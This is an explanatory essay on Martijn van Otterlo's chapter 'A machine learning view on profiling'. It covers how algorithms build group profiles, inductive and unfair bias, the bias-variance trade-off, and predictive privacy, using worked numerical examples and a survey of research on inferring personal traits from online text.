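# Martijn van Otterlo's "A machine learning view on profiling" and how algorithms profile people

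## The chapter, its author and the book it appeared in

Profiling means finding patterns in data, called profiles, and using them to represent, classify or make predictions about a person or a group. Banks use profiles to decide who gets a loan, web shops use them to choose what a visitor sees first, and police and tax authorities use them to pick whom to look at more closely. People have always sorted other people into types, but more recently computers have begun to find the types, in more data than anyone could read, and people often don't know that the types they are placed in exist.

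The machine learning researcher Martijn van Otterlo wrote "A machine learning view on profiling" to explain to readers trained in law and philosophy how algorithms profile people. It is chapter 2 (pages 41 to 64) of *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*, a 2013 Routledge volume that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt edited with Katja de Vries. Van Otterlo's later bibliographies, such as the one in *Archives in Liquid Times* (2017), give the title as "A machine learning perspective on profiling", but the page numbers match, so this is the same chapter.

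### The basic terms

Buying a pair of jeans illustrates the vocabulary. Van Otterlo (2018) points out in *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* that long ago, only the customer and the sales assistant would have faintly remembered the sale. Now security cameras, searches on the shop's website, WiFi tracking inside the store and the payment all leave records. Each recorded property of a person or an event is a feature, such as the customer's age, the hour of the visit, the number of times she looked at the jeans online or the price she paid. A computer can process the data once the shop has a table with one row for each customer and one column for each feature.

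Suppose the shop wants to know which customers will wait for a discount. With machine learning, the computer derives the rule or model from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. The shop supplies records of past customers, including what each of them eventually did, and the learning method searches for a rule that fits. Say it finds that 80 percent of the customers who looked at an item online three times or more bought it only after a price cut. The shop now has a group profile, which it derives from many people's data and applies to anyone who matches it. The next customer who looks at an item three times gets a coupon, although the shop has not asked her whether she is careful with money and does not need her name.

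It may also be wrong about her, since one in five of the people whose data produced that profile paid full price, and the rule doesn't show whether she is like them. Writers on profiling call a profile distributive if every member of the group has the property (all bachelors are unmarried) and non-distributive if the property holds only for the group as a whole, as an average or a frequency. Most profiles of commercial or official interest are non-distributive. Van Otterlo makes the same point in statistical terms, saying that a model learned from many users may be right on average but wrong for the individual it is applied to.

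"Data mining" is the most ambiguous of these related terms. FIDIS's *Descriptive Analysis and Inventory of Profiling Practices*, a report from a European research network on identity in the information society, gives two meanings. People use the term loosely for the whole process of analysing data to find unsuspected relationships. Strictly, data mining is only the step in which an algorithm looks for patterns, and the whole process, which also includes collecting and cleaning the data and interpreting the results, is called knowledge discovery in databases. The strict sense is more useful here because a profile can go wrong at any of the other steps too. Many of the techniques for the mining step come from machine learning, and others come from statistics.

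### What the field had worked out by 2008

Van Otterlo was writing for readers who already knew something about profiling. FIDIS brought together 24 research institutes with European Union funding, and one of its work packages dealt only with profiling. That work led to *Profiling the European Citizen* (Hildebrandt and Gutwirth, 2008), a large volume in which lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists replied to one another's chapters. Its first part is about what profiling is. The second covers applications such as biometrics, location services, loyalty cards, credit scoring and fraud detection at work, and the third is about democracy and the rule of law.

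FIDIS had already divided automated profiling into five operations. An organisation records data, stores them, tracks them over time to link them to the same person, runs algorithms to identify patterns, and monitors new data to see whether they fit the pattern or stand out from it. According to the report, only what somebody records as data counts in the later steps. Recording translates an event into a database entry, which may represent the event poorly or come to do so when circumstances change. Making databases consistent with one another does not solve this problem, since they can all contain the same error.

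The best worked example in the report comes from the information systems researchers Ana Canhoto and James Backhouse, who studied how financial institutions look for money laundering. A bank first collects transactions. It then links those that belong to the same client, because a single payment seldom looks suspicious but a series might. If clients can use several pseudonyms, the bank can link only transactions made under the same one. An analyst searches the linked records for patterns, or checks whether an existing profile fits them, and tests whether the profile picks out suspicious transactions. People then have to interpret the hits and decide which to report to the authorities.

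At that last stage, such systems usually report too much, so the bank needs staff to check the results by hand. If the bank narrows the profile, it misses real cases and risks a fine. In the United Kingdom, failing to disclose a suspicion has been an imprisonable offence since 2002, so everyone involved has good reason to report when in doubt. The number of innocent clients who come under suspicion therefore depends on the penalties as well as the data, and a better algorithm would not change the penalties. Canhoto and Backhouse also found that local attitudes to corruption and banking secrecy affect which transactions people consider suspicious.

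FIDIS also distinguished profiling from ordinary social science. A social scientist typically starts with a hypothesis and tests it against data. Data mining can work that way, but it can also work from the bottom up, with the algorithm generating the hypotheses. In practice an expert mostly guides the search by suggesting which features to examine, because an unguided search finds too many accidental correlations. Someone who works bottom-up usually wants to know whether a correlation is predictive, and has little interest in why it holds. If a person later contests a decision, the organisation may therefore have no reason to offer except that the pattern held in the past.

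The report is less reliable on causes, though. It correctly says that a correlation does not imply a causal relation, but a little later it says that data mining can reveal the causal relationship behind the patterns it finds. The second statement is false as a general claim, and a specialist in learning algorithms would be well placed to catch the error. Even a sophisticated search that finds two features occurring together does not establish whether one causes the other or a third thing causes both.

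Three specialists, Bernhard Anrig, Will Browne and Mark Gasson, contributed a chapter on the role of algorithms to the 2008 volume. Its headings cover many of the standard techniques of the time: decision trees, classification rules, regression, clustering, neural networks and support vector machines. One section explains the difference between supervised and unsupervised methods (roughly, learning from examples with and without the answers attached). No heading addresses why a learning method produces one pattern when several others fit the same data, or what follows for the people the pattern describes. A machine learning researcher could still add something on these questions, and van Otterlo's later references to his own chapter suggest that he did.

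Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's 2008 volume also argued for legal and technological remedies. Ten years later, the computer scientist Arjen de Vries judged in *Citizens in Data Land* that the legal side had made much more progress than the technological one. His essay grew out of a workshop held for the book's anniversary. The workshop also produced Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues' collection *Being Profiled* (2018).

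### The 2013 book and its question

*Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* starts from the practical worry that data mining, behavioural advertising, intelligence profiling and personalised news feeds may have undone some of the assumptions legal systems make about how people come to be known and judged. Hildebrandt and de Vries tied privacy to due process, instead of following the habit of treating it as only a matter of data security or anonymity. By due process they mean the right to contest how profiling systems categorise people and decide about them. People can make little use of that right unless they know that a profile exists and understand it to some extent. The shop's customer with her coupon neither knows about her profile nor understands it. Anonymity would not help her much, since the profile works without her name.

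The "computational turn" in the book's title refers to machines that both extend human perception and have a perception of their own. In her opening chapter, Katja de Vries compares learning algorithms in the first role to a pair of glasses, and in the second to a companion such as a sniffer dog, which can surprise its handler by what it perceives. She adds that how an algorithm reaches its model is often opaque, sometimes because a company keeps it secret, but more often because the calculations are too long and complicated for anyone to follow. The second kind of opacity is harder for lawyers to deal with, because a court can order a company to disclose a secret, but disclosure doesn't make the calculations any simpler.

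After that introduction the book has three parts. "Data science" contains only van Otterlo's chapter. "Anticipating machines" has four chapters, by Lorenzo Magnani, Ian Kerr, Elena Esposito and Antoinette Rouvroy. "Resistance & solutions" has three, one by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, one by Bert-Jaap Koops and one by Hildebrandt. These authors come from philosophy, law, sociology and media studies. Kerr, for instance, approaches predictive technology in *Prediction, Presumption, Preemption* through the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. and his theory that law consists of predicting what courts will do. By the publisher's count, "Data science" takes up 26 pages and "Anticipating machines" 101.

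Van Otterlo's chapter therefore contains most of the book's technical material, though de Vries also discusses supervised and unsupervised learning in her introduction. She ends with four lessons from the whole collection, the first two of which are about machine learning itself. The first is that a machine given general instructions for spotting similarity, rather than a fixed definition of each class, gains some independence in how it perceives the world. The second is that there are many ways to make a machine generalise, and none works best in every situation. The third is that it is hard to tell a correct machine categorisation from an incorrect one, and the fourth is that whether a solution is good is a political question. The fourth depends on the second. Because no method is best for everything, an organisation can't defend its choice by saying that it simply used the right one, and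 it is fair to ask who benefits from that choice.

The book's readers seem to have been mainly lawyers. Devin Frank reviewed it for the *Birkbeck Law Review* in 2014 and particularly praised its discussions of data mining, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Ann Kristin Glenster reviewed it for the *Cambridge Law Journal* in 2017.

### Van Otterlo's research, and what he later drew from the chapter

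Van Otterlo came to profiling from a technical and rather abstract area of artificial intelligence. A database of computer science publications lists at least 28 works by him between 2004 and 2021. His 2008 doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2009, is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The mathematical framework behind it, the Markov decision process, describes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Most work in that field described each situation as a list of numbers. Van Otterlo worked on versions that use logic to describe objects and the relations between them, so that a program can learn one rule about any box on any table instead of learning about each box separately. He and Marco Wiering published a book on reinforcement learning in 2012. Other papers from those years apply relational methods to robots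 handling objects, to images of houses, and to sentences about where things are.

None of that is about profiling people, but it bears on how he would explain it. He spent years choosing between numerical and logical descriptions of the same problem, so he knows that the choice limits what a program can learn and that some learned models are much easier to read than others. In 2018 he described deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress in AI, as very much like a black box, and said that more declarative models, which state their rules openly, are better suited to explaining decisions. His later work turned towards ethics and law, including a 2017 paper on replacing black boxes with "white boxes" that have ethical codes written into them and a 2020 paper on explainable AI for legal settings. The 2013 chapter looks like one of his first publications in that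 direction.

The chapter is not freely available online, and there seems to be no preprint. Van Otterlo cites it repeatedly, each time for a particular point, in *Gatekeeping Algorithms*, an essay on what happens to archives, libraries and society when algorithms take over selecting information. The citations give a fair idea of what he thought the chapter had established, but not of its order or reasoning, and the examples around them are often more recent than 2013.

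Some of van Otterlo's citations of the chapter concern profiling as part of a larger change. He lists profiling with big data, smartphones and networked household devices as one of the innovations that connect people to a growing body of data. In the essay he divides this change into digitalisation, which turns physical interactions into data, and algorithmisation, in which algorithms take over tasks that use the data. Profiling needs both. He also cites the chapter for the most familiar use of profiles, where a service learns from its users' data how to adapt search results or recommendations to each of them.

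Van Otterlo cites the chapter for the claim that profiling carries a new privacy risk because it can reveal knowledge that was not there before. He also cites it for the possibility of predicting things that people do not know about themselves. His example, someone who has depression without knowing it, comes from a discussion of Facebook's 2017 plans to predict suicides from users' posts, so only the general idea can come from the chapter.

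The remaining citations are about bias. Van Otterlo writes that people tend to think algorithms are objective because they are mathematical, and he cites the chapter for the claim that they are in fact heavily biased, meaning here that they can treat some groups of people unfairly. A few lines later he cites it for the bias-variance trade-off, the statistical tension between a model too rigid to capture a pattern and one so flexible that it also picks up chance features of its examples. He cites it once more for the bias that comes from choosing a class of models before any learning starts. He uses the same word for all three, although a model can have plenty of bias in the statistical sense without being unfair to anyone.

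## How machine learning turns data into a profile

Van Otterlo's three meanings of "bias" belong to different stages of learning. The shop that wants to know which customers will wait for a discount can illustrate these stages.

A retailer has to decide what to record about its customers. Suppose it keeps five yes/no features for each one: whether she is under 30, looked at a particular item at least three times, visited the store, has a loyalty card, and bought something in the last sale. Hildebrandt (2018), in *Preregistration of machine learning research design. Against P-hacking*, warns that developers often settle for data that are easy to get but not necessarily relevant or complete. They also clean the data beforehand and may discard something important as noise.

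Next the developers choose a hypothesis space, the set of rules or models that the learning method can consider. It might contain decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. FIDIS gives the example of a tree that withholds an insurance brochure from anyone who lives in a certain postcode or earns less than €5,000 a year. Anyone can read such a rule, though it treats someone who earns €4,999 quite differently from someone who earns €5,000. The space might instead contain neural networks, which combine the features through numerical weights. They can handle hundreds of interacting variables, but their results come without explicit reasoning.

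The method then searches this space for a rule that fits. It needs a criterion for comparing rules, such as the number of past customers each one gets wrong, and a way to choose which rules to try, since it usually can't try them all. *Designing Algorithms for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (Cornuéjols and Vrain, 2020) describes the space, the criterion and the search method as the three choices behind any learning algorithm.

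A rule that fits past customers may still fail on others, so the shop tests it on people whose records it didn't use to find the rule. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, describes a typical split of 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for checking. She adds that nobody can train a system on future data. The customers in the 20 percent visited the same shop in the same period as the rest, so testing the rule on them cannot show whether it will still work after a competitor cuts its prices.

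Then a new customer comes in. The shop records her five features, applies the rule and acts on the answer.

### Learning with and without labels

The shop knows what each past customer eventually did. That outcome is the label, and learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The task is classification if the label is a category and usually regression if it is a number, such as the amount a customer will spend.

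Labels can be unreliable. In lecture slides, Hildebrandt (2023) asks who decides what a label means and who attaches it to the examples. For example, a bank looking for money laundering knows which clients its staff reported, but it seldom knows which ones laundered money. If it uses the reports as labels, the model will predict whom its staff would report and reproduce their mistakes.

Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. Its best-known form is clustering, in which an algorithm groups people with similar features and somebody afterwards gives the groups names like "bargain hunters". The groups depend on how the analyst measures similarity. Suppose one customer is 25 and spent €40, another is 27 and spent €400, and a third is 65 and spent €45. If the analyst plots age in years against spending in euros and measures the straight-line distance between customers, the 25-year-old is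 closest to the 65-year-old. If she enters spending in hundreds of euros, the two young customers are closest. Some methods also require her to choose the number of clusters in advance. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, give this as an example of inductive bias and recommend trying several sets of assumptions to see how the results change.

### Why learning needs inductive bias

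Supervised learning also needs assumptions, as counting the possible rules shows. Five yes/no features distinguish 2^5 = 32 kinds of customer. A rule labels each kind "will wait" or "won't wait", so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

Suppose the shop has seen 20 of the 32 kinds of customer, and that customers of the same kind always behaved alike. Eliminating every rule that gets one of those 20 kinds wrong leaves 2^12 = 4,096 rules, all of which fit the data perfectly. For any kind of customer the shop has not seen, half of these rules predict that she will wait and half that she won't. Even if the shop had seen 31 kinds, two rules would remain, and they would make opposite predictions about the last kind.

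A learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose textbook Hildebrandt follows closely, called this the futility of bias-free learning. He called the assumptions that provide this basis inductive bias.

One such assumption is that the right rule is a simple "and" statement, like "under 30 and no loyalty card". Such a rule requires each feature to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it, which leaves 3^5 = 243 possible rules instead of 4.3 billion. The shop can then generalise from few examples, but it can no longer express "under 30 *or* no loyalty card", however many customers behave that way.

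The developers could also keep all the rules and have the method prefer some of them, for example short decision trees over long ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls such preferences soft inductive biases and argues that restricting the hypothesis space is unnecessary. Van Otterlo's 2018 essay instead places the bias in the choice of a class of models, whose details the method then learns. A company that uses an enormous neural network hardly restricts its hypothesis space, but the network still has inductive bias in its preferences, where an outsider will find it harder to identify.

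No assumption suits every problem. If all 4.3 billion rules were equally likely to be true, every learning method would on average be right about half the time on kinds of customer it had not seen. Katja de Vries drew a political lesson from such results, and some philosophers argue that learning algorithms must contain value judgements because data alone never determine which rule is right. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds some of these arguments hasty, because developers can also have good reasons for an assumption that concern only getting the answer right. He still accepts the conclusion, because putting those reasons into practice inevitably involves other value judgements. His position seems better, since a shop can assume that similar customers behave similarly without making a value judgement, but it makes one when it decides which customers count as similar.

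### Overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off

A flexible method can fit coincidences in its data. If the only four lunchtime customers in the data all waited for a discount, it may learn that lunchtime customers wait for discounts. This is called overfitting, where the model matches its examples closely but does worse on new people. A rigid method avoids this mistake but may miss real patterns.

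When the prediction is a number, statisticians can split the error exactly. Let y be what a new customer spends, f the true average for customers with her features, and ŷ the prediction of a model that learned from a random sample of past customers. Then

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + Var(ŷ) + σ²

E is the average over many possible samples and new customers. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the predictions are on average. The second is the variance, or how much the predictions would change with a different sample. The last is noise, the variation among customers with identical features.

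Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Customers of a certain type spend €50 on average, with a standard deviation of €10, so the noise variance is 100. A rigid method predicts €44 on average, with little variation between samples, while a flexible one averages €49 but varies a lot. The table assumes that the variance of the predictions is inversely proportional to sample size.

| Method and sample | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
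|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, 1,000 customers | 36 | 9 | 100 | 145 |
| Flexible, 1,000 customers | 1 | 64 | 100 | 165 |
| Rigid, 4,000 customers | 36 | 2.25 | 100 | 138.25 |
| Flexible, 4,000 customers | 1 | 16 | 100 | 117 |

The more biased method is better with 1,000 customers but worse with 4,000. More data don't reduce the noise, which makes up most of the error in every row. The shop would need better features to reduce that noise.

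Textbooks used to conclude that a model should not have too many parameters (adjustable numbers, such as a network's weights), because error on new cases first falls and then rises as a model grows. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how this error may fall a second time when developers keep enlarging a network that already fits its training data perfectly. The formula still holds for such networks, but the rule of thumb that more parameters always mean more variance does not.

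### A worked example with 1,000 people

In another hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 people have a trait that a company wants to detect. A pattern in the data fits 60 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900.

The pattern therefore flags 150 people, and 60 of them, or 40 percent, have the trait. That is four times the rate in the whole population, so the pattern is informative. But 90 of the 150 don't have the trait, and the pattern misses 40 people who do.

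Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it classifies correctly, is (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure of a profile when the trait is rare, because a program that always answered "no" would reach 90 percent here without detecting anybody who has the trait.

The company gets a second clue, which is four times as common among people with the trait as among people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). Among the 150, the odds that a person has the trait are 60 to 90, or 2 to 3. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 8 to 3, or a probability of 8/11 (about 73 percent). For example, if the clue applies to 80 percent of people with the trait and 20 percent of the others, it picks out 48 of the 60 and 18 of the 90.

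This works only if the clues are conditionally independent. Among people with the trait, those who fit the pattern must be no more likely than the rest to show the second clue, and the same must hold among people without the trait. Two clues from the same shopping trip would probably fail this condition, and the company would be counting much of its evidence twice. If the condition holds, though, a few weak clues can add up to a fairly strong guess.

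### Accurate for the group, wrong for the member

In the group of 150, sixty people have the trait and ninety don't, so the 40 percent profile is non-distributive, meaning it is true only of the group as a whole. A. Vedder, who wrote this part of the FIDIS report, gives the example of a group with a 30 percent chance of dying before the age of 30. The profile is distributive if every member has that chance, but non-distributive if 30 percent is only the average, in which case some members may be in hardly any danger. An insurer can't tell which is true from the death rate alone. It may therefore refuse someone life insurance because of the average health risk in his postcode, even if he is a clear exception.

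Vedder concludes that non-distributive profiles raise fairness problems but fall outside traditional privacy rules, because nobody can trace the information back to an individual. This is hard to accept in full, because in the example with 1,000 people the company's estimate for one person rises from 10 to 40 and then to 73 percent, even though the profile is non-distributive throughout. The company has learned something about her, though it may be wrong. Vedder's argument about control is more convincing. If some people withdraw their data, the profile changes for everyone else it applies to, so individual control over data can't determine what happens to the group.

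### Inductive bias and unfair bias

Van Otterlo illustrates a biased algorithm with two rules for a bank that sells life insurance. One refuses a policy if the applicant is female and over 60. The other refuses if f(sex) × g(age) is greater than 3.78, and he stipulates that both rules make the same decisions. The discrimination is obvious in the first rule but hard to see in the second, because a reader doesn't know what f and g do or why the threshold is 3.78. If the bank learned these from data, the reader would also have to examine the data and the learning process.

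For example, let f be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let g be the applicant's age times 0.063. Since 60 × 0.063 = 3.78, the product of f and g exceeds the threshold of 3.78 only for women over 60. The formula looks technical, but applicants are still refused for being women over 60.

Both rules have unfair bias, meaning that they systematically disadvantage some people without good justification. The bank can't even use the risk of death to justify its rule, since women live longer than men on average. The first rule may still involve no inductive bias, because a bank employee could have written it without any learning. The shop's preference for "and" statements is an inductive bias, but it harms nobody by itself.

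An inductive bias can still lead to unfair bias. Suppose the shop's method can use only one threshold for everybody, but the right threshold differs between a large group and a small one. The threshold that minimises total errors will suit the large group, and most of the mistakes will affect the small group. Waters and Honenberger therefore judge a bias by whether it makes the system inaccurate, treats people unfairly or departs from a sound way of reasoning. They do not consider a bias unacceptable just because its results are unequal. They accept a prostate cancer test that gives more false alarms for men than for women, but reject a prediction of reoffending that gives more false alarms for African Americans than for white Americans.

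Removing a sensitive feature from the data does not reliably prevent discrimination. As Hildebrandt notes, protected characteristics often correlate with seemingly harmless ones, which can then serve as substitutes. The bank could drop sex from its data and still refuse largely the same people based on their shopping habits, and the discrimination would be harder to see.

### Whether enough data can replace theory

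Some big data enthusiasts think most of these choices will stop mattering. Van Otterlo reports the view that bottom-up analysis can replace hypothesis-driven research altogether. Its slogan, "the end of theory", comes from the title of a 2008 *Wired* article by Chris Anderson.

The spending table supports part of this. With four times the data, the flexible method overtook the rigid one, so data can replace some assumptions about the shape of a pattern. Hildebrandt answers that hypotheses are still involved, because developers create the hypothesis space and the data only test what is in it. The counting argument supports her point, since it depends on which cases the shop has seen, not on how many customers it has. A million more customers of the same 20 kinds would still leave 4,096 rules. *Saving Machine Learning from p-hacking* makes a similar point about a series of coin flips. The flipping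 may have been biased, somebody may have swapped the coin halfway, or the coin may have been made of chocolate and affected by room temperature. The record of flips may fit all of these explanations, so choosing between them requires a criterion from outside the record.

Her best example is a system for predicting death from pneumonia. It was highly accurate on its data, but it classed patients with asthma, chest pain or heart disease as low-risk. Doctors saw at once that this was wrong. Relatively few such patients die because hospitals admit them and watch them closely. A million more records from the same hospitals would only have made the pattern look more certain. Noticing the error took knowledge of how hospitals work. The error would have been deadly if doctors had used the prediction to decide whom to send home.

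Hildebrandt also describes a practice she calls P-hacking, with a capital P for "performance metric". If a system scores 67 percent on one measure and 98 percent on another, its developers will be tempted to report only the second. In the example with 1,000 people, a seller could advertise 87 percent accuracy, or say that the people the system flags are four times as likely as average to have the trait, without mentioning that 60 percent of them don't have it. Which figure matters depends on what the profile is for and the consequences of a mistake, not on the amount of data. She proposes requiring anyone who markets such a system to register its research design.

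She goes too far when she argues in her 2019 article that machine learning assumes an ideal mathematical function connecting inputs to outputs, and that no such function exists for human behaviour. A profile can be useful without one if, say, 40 percent of the people who match it have the trait, as long as that share stays roughly stable. Stability is a less demanding assumption, but it may still fail because, as she notes, people react to measurement. For example, once customers find out that looking at an item three times gets them a coupon, many more will look three times.

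### Profiling from free text

In 2013, when van Otterlo's chapter appeared, a developer who wanted to infer a trait from someone's writing normally had to train a model for that trait. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling people from transcribed speech, traces how this has changed. Researchers in the 2013 PAN author-profiling contest were building classifiers for age and gender. Collecting labels was a large part of such work. For the 2020 dataset RedDust, Tigunova and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for phrases in which people stated their profession, age or family status.

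Large language models have removed the need for labelled training data. Their developers train them on large amounts of general text, and a user can paste in someone's comments and ask for the writer's likely age, job or home town. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that such models can infer personal attributes from Reddit comments without having memorised the text. They tested the models on 520 real profiles labelled with eight attributes, using the labels only to check the answers. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that the models have made such inference more accurate and possible on a large scale, and that some can also do it from images.

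The learning steps still take place, but the person doing the profiling no longer carries them out. She doesn't choose features or a hypothesis space, and the group patterns are somewhere in the model's weights, mixed with everything else it learned. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that most studies used tidy texts chosen because they contained personal clues, and covered a fixed list of attributes, while people's real online activity is messier. It is therefore uncertain how well the results apply to a particular person's posts. The old method required labelled examples, which a developer could also use to measure the error rate. Someone who simply asks a language model has none, and may never find out how often it is wrong.

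## What profiles reveal and how they can be used to influence people

A guess about someone can change how others treat them even if nobody checks it. In response to Facebook's 2017 plans to predict suicides, van Otterlo imagined a message the company might send to a user's friend. In it, Facebook says that it has analysed the user's recent posts, that "with 0.63 probability" he is likely to commit suicide, and that its confidence is medium. It then asks the friend to keep an eye on him.

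Van Otterlo's other example, a user who doesn't know she is depressed, fits poorly with the usual idea of privacy, in which a person has a secret and decides whom to tell. She can't keep her depression secret if she doesn't know about it, and she would also find it hard to deny.

The probability of 0.63 is the least plausible part of the example. Suppose one user in 1,000 will attempt suicide in the coming months. Before the algorithm reads a user's posts, the odds are 1 to 999. A probability of 0.63 means odds of about 1.7 to 1, so the posts would have to contain a combination of signs about 1,700 times as common among people who will attempt suicide as among people who won't. If each clue has a likelihood ratio of 4, like the second clue in the earlier example with 1,000 people, the system would need six conditionally independent clues. A real system would more likely report much lower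 probabilities, or send alarming messages about many people who are in no danger.

Facebook did go ahead. Mühlhoff (2021) reports in *Predictive privacy* that the company announced a system that identifies suicidal users from their posts and automatically informs the authorities in acute cases. Van Otterlo contrasts Facebook's plans with a 2001 study in which researchers posing as library visitors asked public librarians for information about committing suicide. Most librarians treated this like any other request. He sees this as professional restraint, since they provided information without judging the person who asked. They respected the visitor's privacy, but they might have missed someone who needed help, so it isn't obvious that they did better.

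### Why consent and secrecy protect so little

Privacy law and computer security developed to protect records that someone wants to keep private. A burglar or hacker can steal such a record. A researcher can also identify the person in a record after the name has been removed, as Latanya Sweeney did in the 1990s when she found the governor of Massachusetts in the anonymised hospital data of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents. In a later article, also called *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) argues that prediction is a different kind of threat. There may be no record to steal, because the information about the person does not exist until the model produces it.

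This is possible because of data from other people. Some Facebook users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, and Facebook can pair this with their likes to create labelled examples for supervised learning. If only half a percent of two billion users stated their orientation, that would give ten million examples. Facebook could then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who deliberately left it blank. In Mühlhoff's account, the minority of users who disclose a trait determine what becomes predictable about all the others. Removing names from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the prediction relies only on the link between likes and orientation.

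A user can still withhold her likes, and a model with no data about her can infer little. But she can't know which likes are revealing, so to be safe she would have to withhold nearly all of them.

Mühlhoff calls what she loses "predictive privacy". Under his 2021 definition, someone violates it by predicting sensitive information about a person or group, against their will or without their knowledge, using data from many other people, if the predictions lead to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, which is sensible because an employer who wrongly guesses that an applicant is pregnant may still reject her.

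Van Otterlo's argument about what he calls the "prediction gap" is less convincing. He says that statistics about smokers describe a population, and that applying them to a particular smoker, Alice, is a bet on a single case that traditional statistics doesn't support. But people can act on a probability without treating it as certain. An insurer can charge Alice somewhat more without concluding that she will get cancer. Problems arise when the decision is all or nothing, as it often is. The friend either gets the message or doesn't, and a bank usually either grants a mortgage or refuses it.

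Pregnancy prediction, which became public in 2012, shows that people need to know very little to supply the examples a model learns from. American retailers tracked purchases through loyalty programmes and credit cards. When customers bought baby products, they labelled their own earlier purchases, which the retailers could then search for early signs of pregnancy. Mühlhoff repeats the claim that the models could detect a pregnancy before the woman knew. This would fit van Otterlo's point well, but many of the early signs presumably appear because a woman already knows she is pregnant and has started to buy different things, so it is easier to believe that a retailer could find out before her family does.

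### When a guess becomes data

A company can store and sell its guesses about people like any other data. Custers (2018), in *Profiling as inferred data*, therefore treats profiles as new data, which other organisations can feed into further profiles. He acknowledges that this may help, for example when a good estimate fills a gap in a record or exposes a mistake, but he worries that it also amplifies errors. An insurer may set premiums using people's incomes together with credit scores from a data broker. If the broker derived the scores partly from income, income influences the premium twice.

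Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of customers will make a claim and that low income doubles the odds. The probability for a low-income customer is then about 18 percent. If the credit score only reflects income, but the insurer treats it as separate evidence and doubles the odds again, the result is about 31 percent. The insurer can avoid this double counting by fitting one model to both features and to its customers' actual claims, because the model can learn that the score adds nothing. This is harder if the insurer buys a finished risk score and doesn't know what went into it.

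Custers calls such effects positive feedback loops, although counting income twice only becomes a loop if the higher premium leaves the customer short of money, she misses a payment, and the broker lowers her score. The next insurer then sees the lower score as new evidence that she was a bad risk. Because the profile helped cause the missed payment, comparing it with what happened will not reveal the mistake.

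### How much researchers can infer

The best-known early study of trait inference appeared in 2013. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel started with a table of Facebook users and about 55,000 likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked something. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they used singular value decomposition to reduce the table to 100 components, in effect replacing the likes with 100 columns that summarise which likes tend to go together. They then predicted users' traits from these columns.

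The study covered more than 58,000 people. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, it could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80 percent of cases, while for personality the correlation between the prediction and a questionnaire score was only 0.29 to 0.43. For the 80 percent figure, Kosinski and his co-authors measured how often the model gives a user who has the trait a higher score than one who doesn't. This is not the share of men labeled gay who are gay, which may be far lower if the trait is rare.

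The correlations are also weaker than they may sound. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and posts with a correlation of up to 0.43. Squaring this gives 0.18, the share of the variation in income that the prediction accounts for. The typical error is therefore only about 10 percent smaller than if one guessed the average income for everybody (√(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.90). An advertiser with a million customers can make money from that, but an employer who used it to estimate what salary a particular applicant would accept would often be badly wrong.

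More recently, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported that open language models infer attributes such as age, location and gender from online text with around 50 percent accuracy. That accuracy would be little better than chance for gender, but remarkable for someone's home town.

Yan and colleagues focus mainly on defence. They argue that hiding revealing words isn't enough, because a model can reason from the clues that remain. Their method therefore combines anonymisation with changes that make the model refuse to answer, which together bring accuracy below 5 percent. That is a large effect, though making a model refuse is a different kind of protection from removing the clues. The method also comes too late for posts that somebody has already copied.

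People now reveal a lot in conversations with AI systems too. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models can infer personality traits from free-form chats, and that the leakage accumulates over repeated conversations. *InferPriv* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a model must guess a private attribute of a writer from a single outgoing message, without seeing the writer's stored memories or the task that led to the message. Asking for a particular meal doesn't count as a private attribute, so the model would have to guess, say, the illness behind the request, and it must not confuse the writer with a relative. The model may make three guesses, so a score that credits any of them would overstate the success of a snooper who acts on the first.

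### Whether people would judge any better

People also judge strangers by type. Kohl and Eisler (2021), in *The Pixelated Person*, defend profiling against the complaint that it treats people as members of a group instead of as individuals. An employer who prefers applicants with good grades is stereotyping, and so is a traveller who picks an airline for its safety record. Following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, they argue that a sound general rule often produces fewer mistakes than case-by-case judgement, which leaves more room for inconsistency. They also reject the idea that it is fairer to judge someone only by her own past. They argue that doing so assumes she won't change, and that her data mean nothing until somebody compares them with other people's.

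One 2015 study that van Otterlo cites found that computers often predict personality traits better than colleagues, friends and family do. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to generalising as such, because the alternative to a statistical profile may well be a worse guess by a person who is more confident in it.

Kohl and Eisler also claim that stereotyping makes judgement more transparent and lets people influence how others see them, for instance by working for better grades. This is true of grades, but not of most of the profiles in this section. ZestFinance, an American lender, used features such as whether applicants typed in capital letters and how long they spent reading the terms and conditions. An applicant can't work towards a better profile if she doesn't know that these features count, and Mühlhoff reports that operators of such systems say they don't know why some of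 the features matter.

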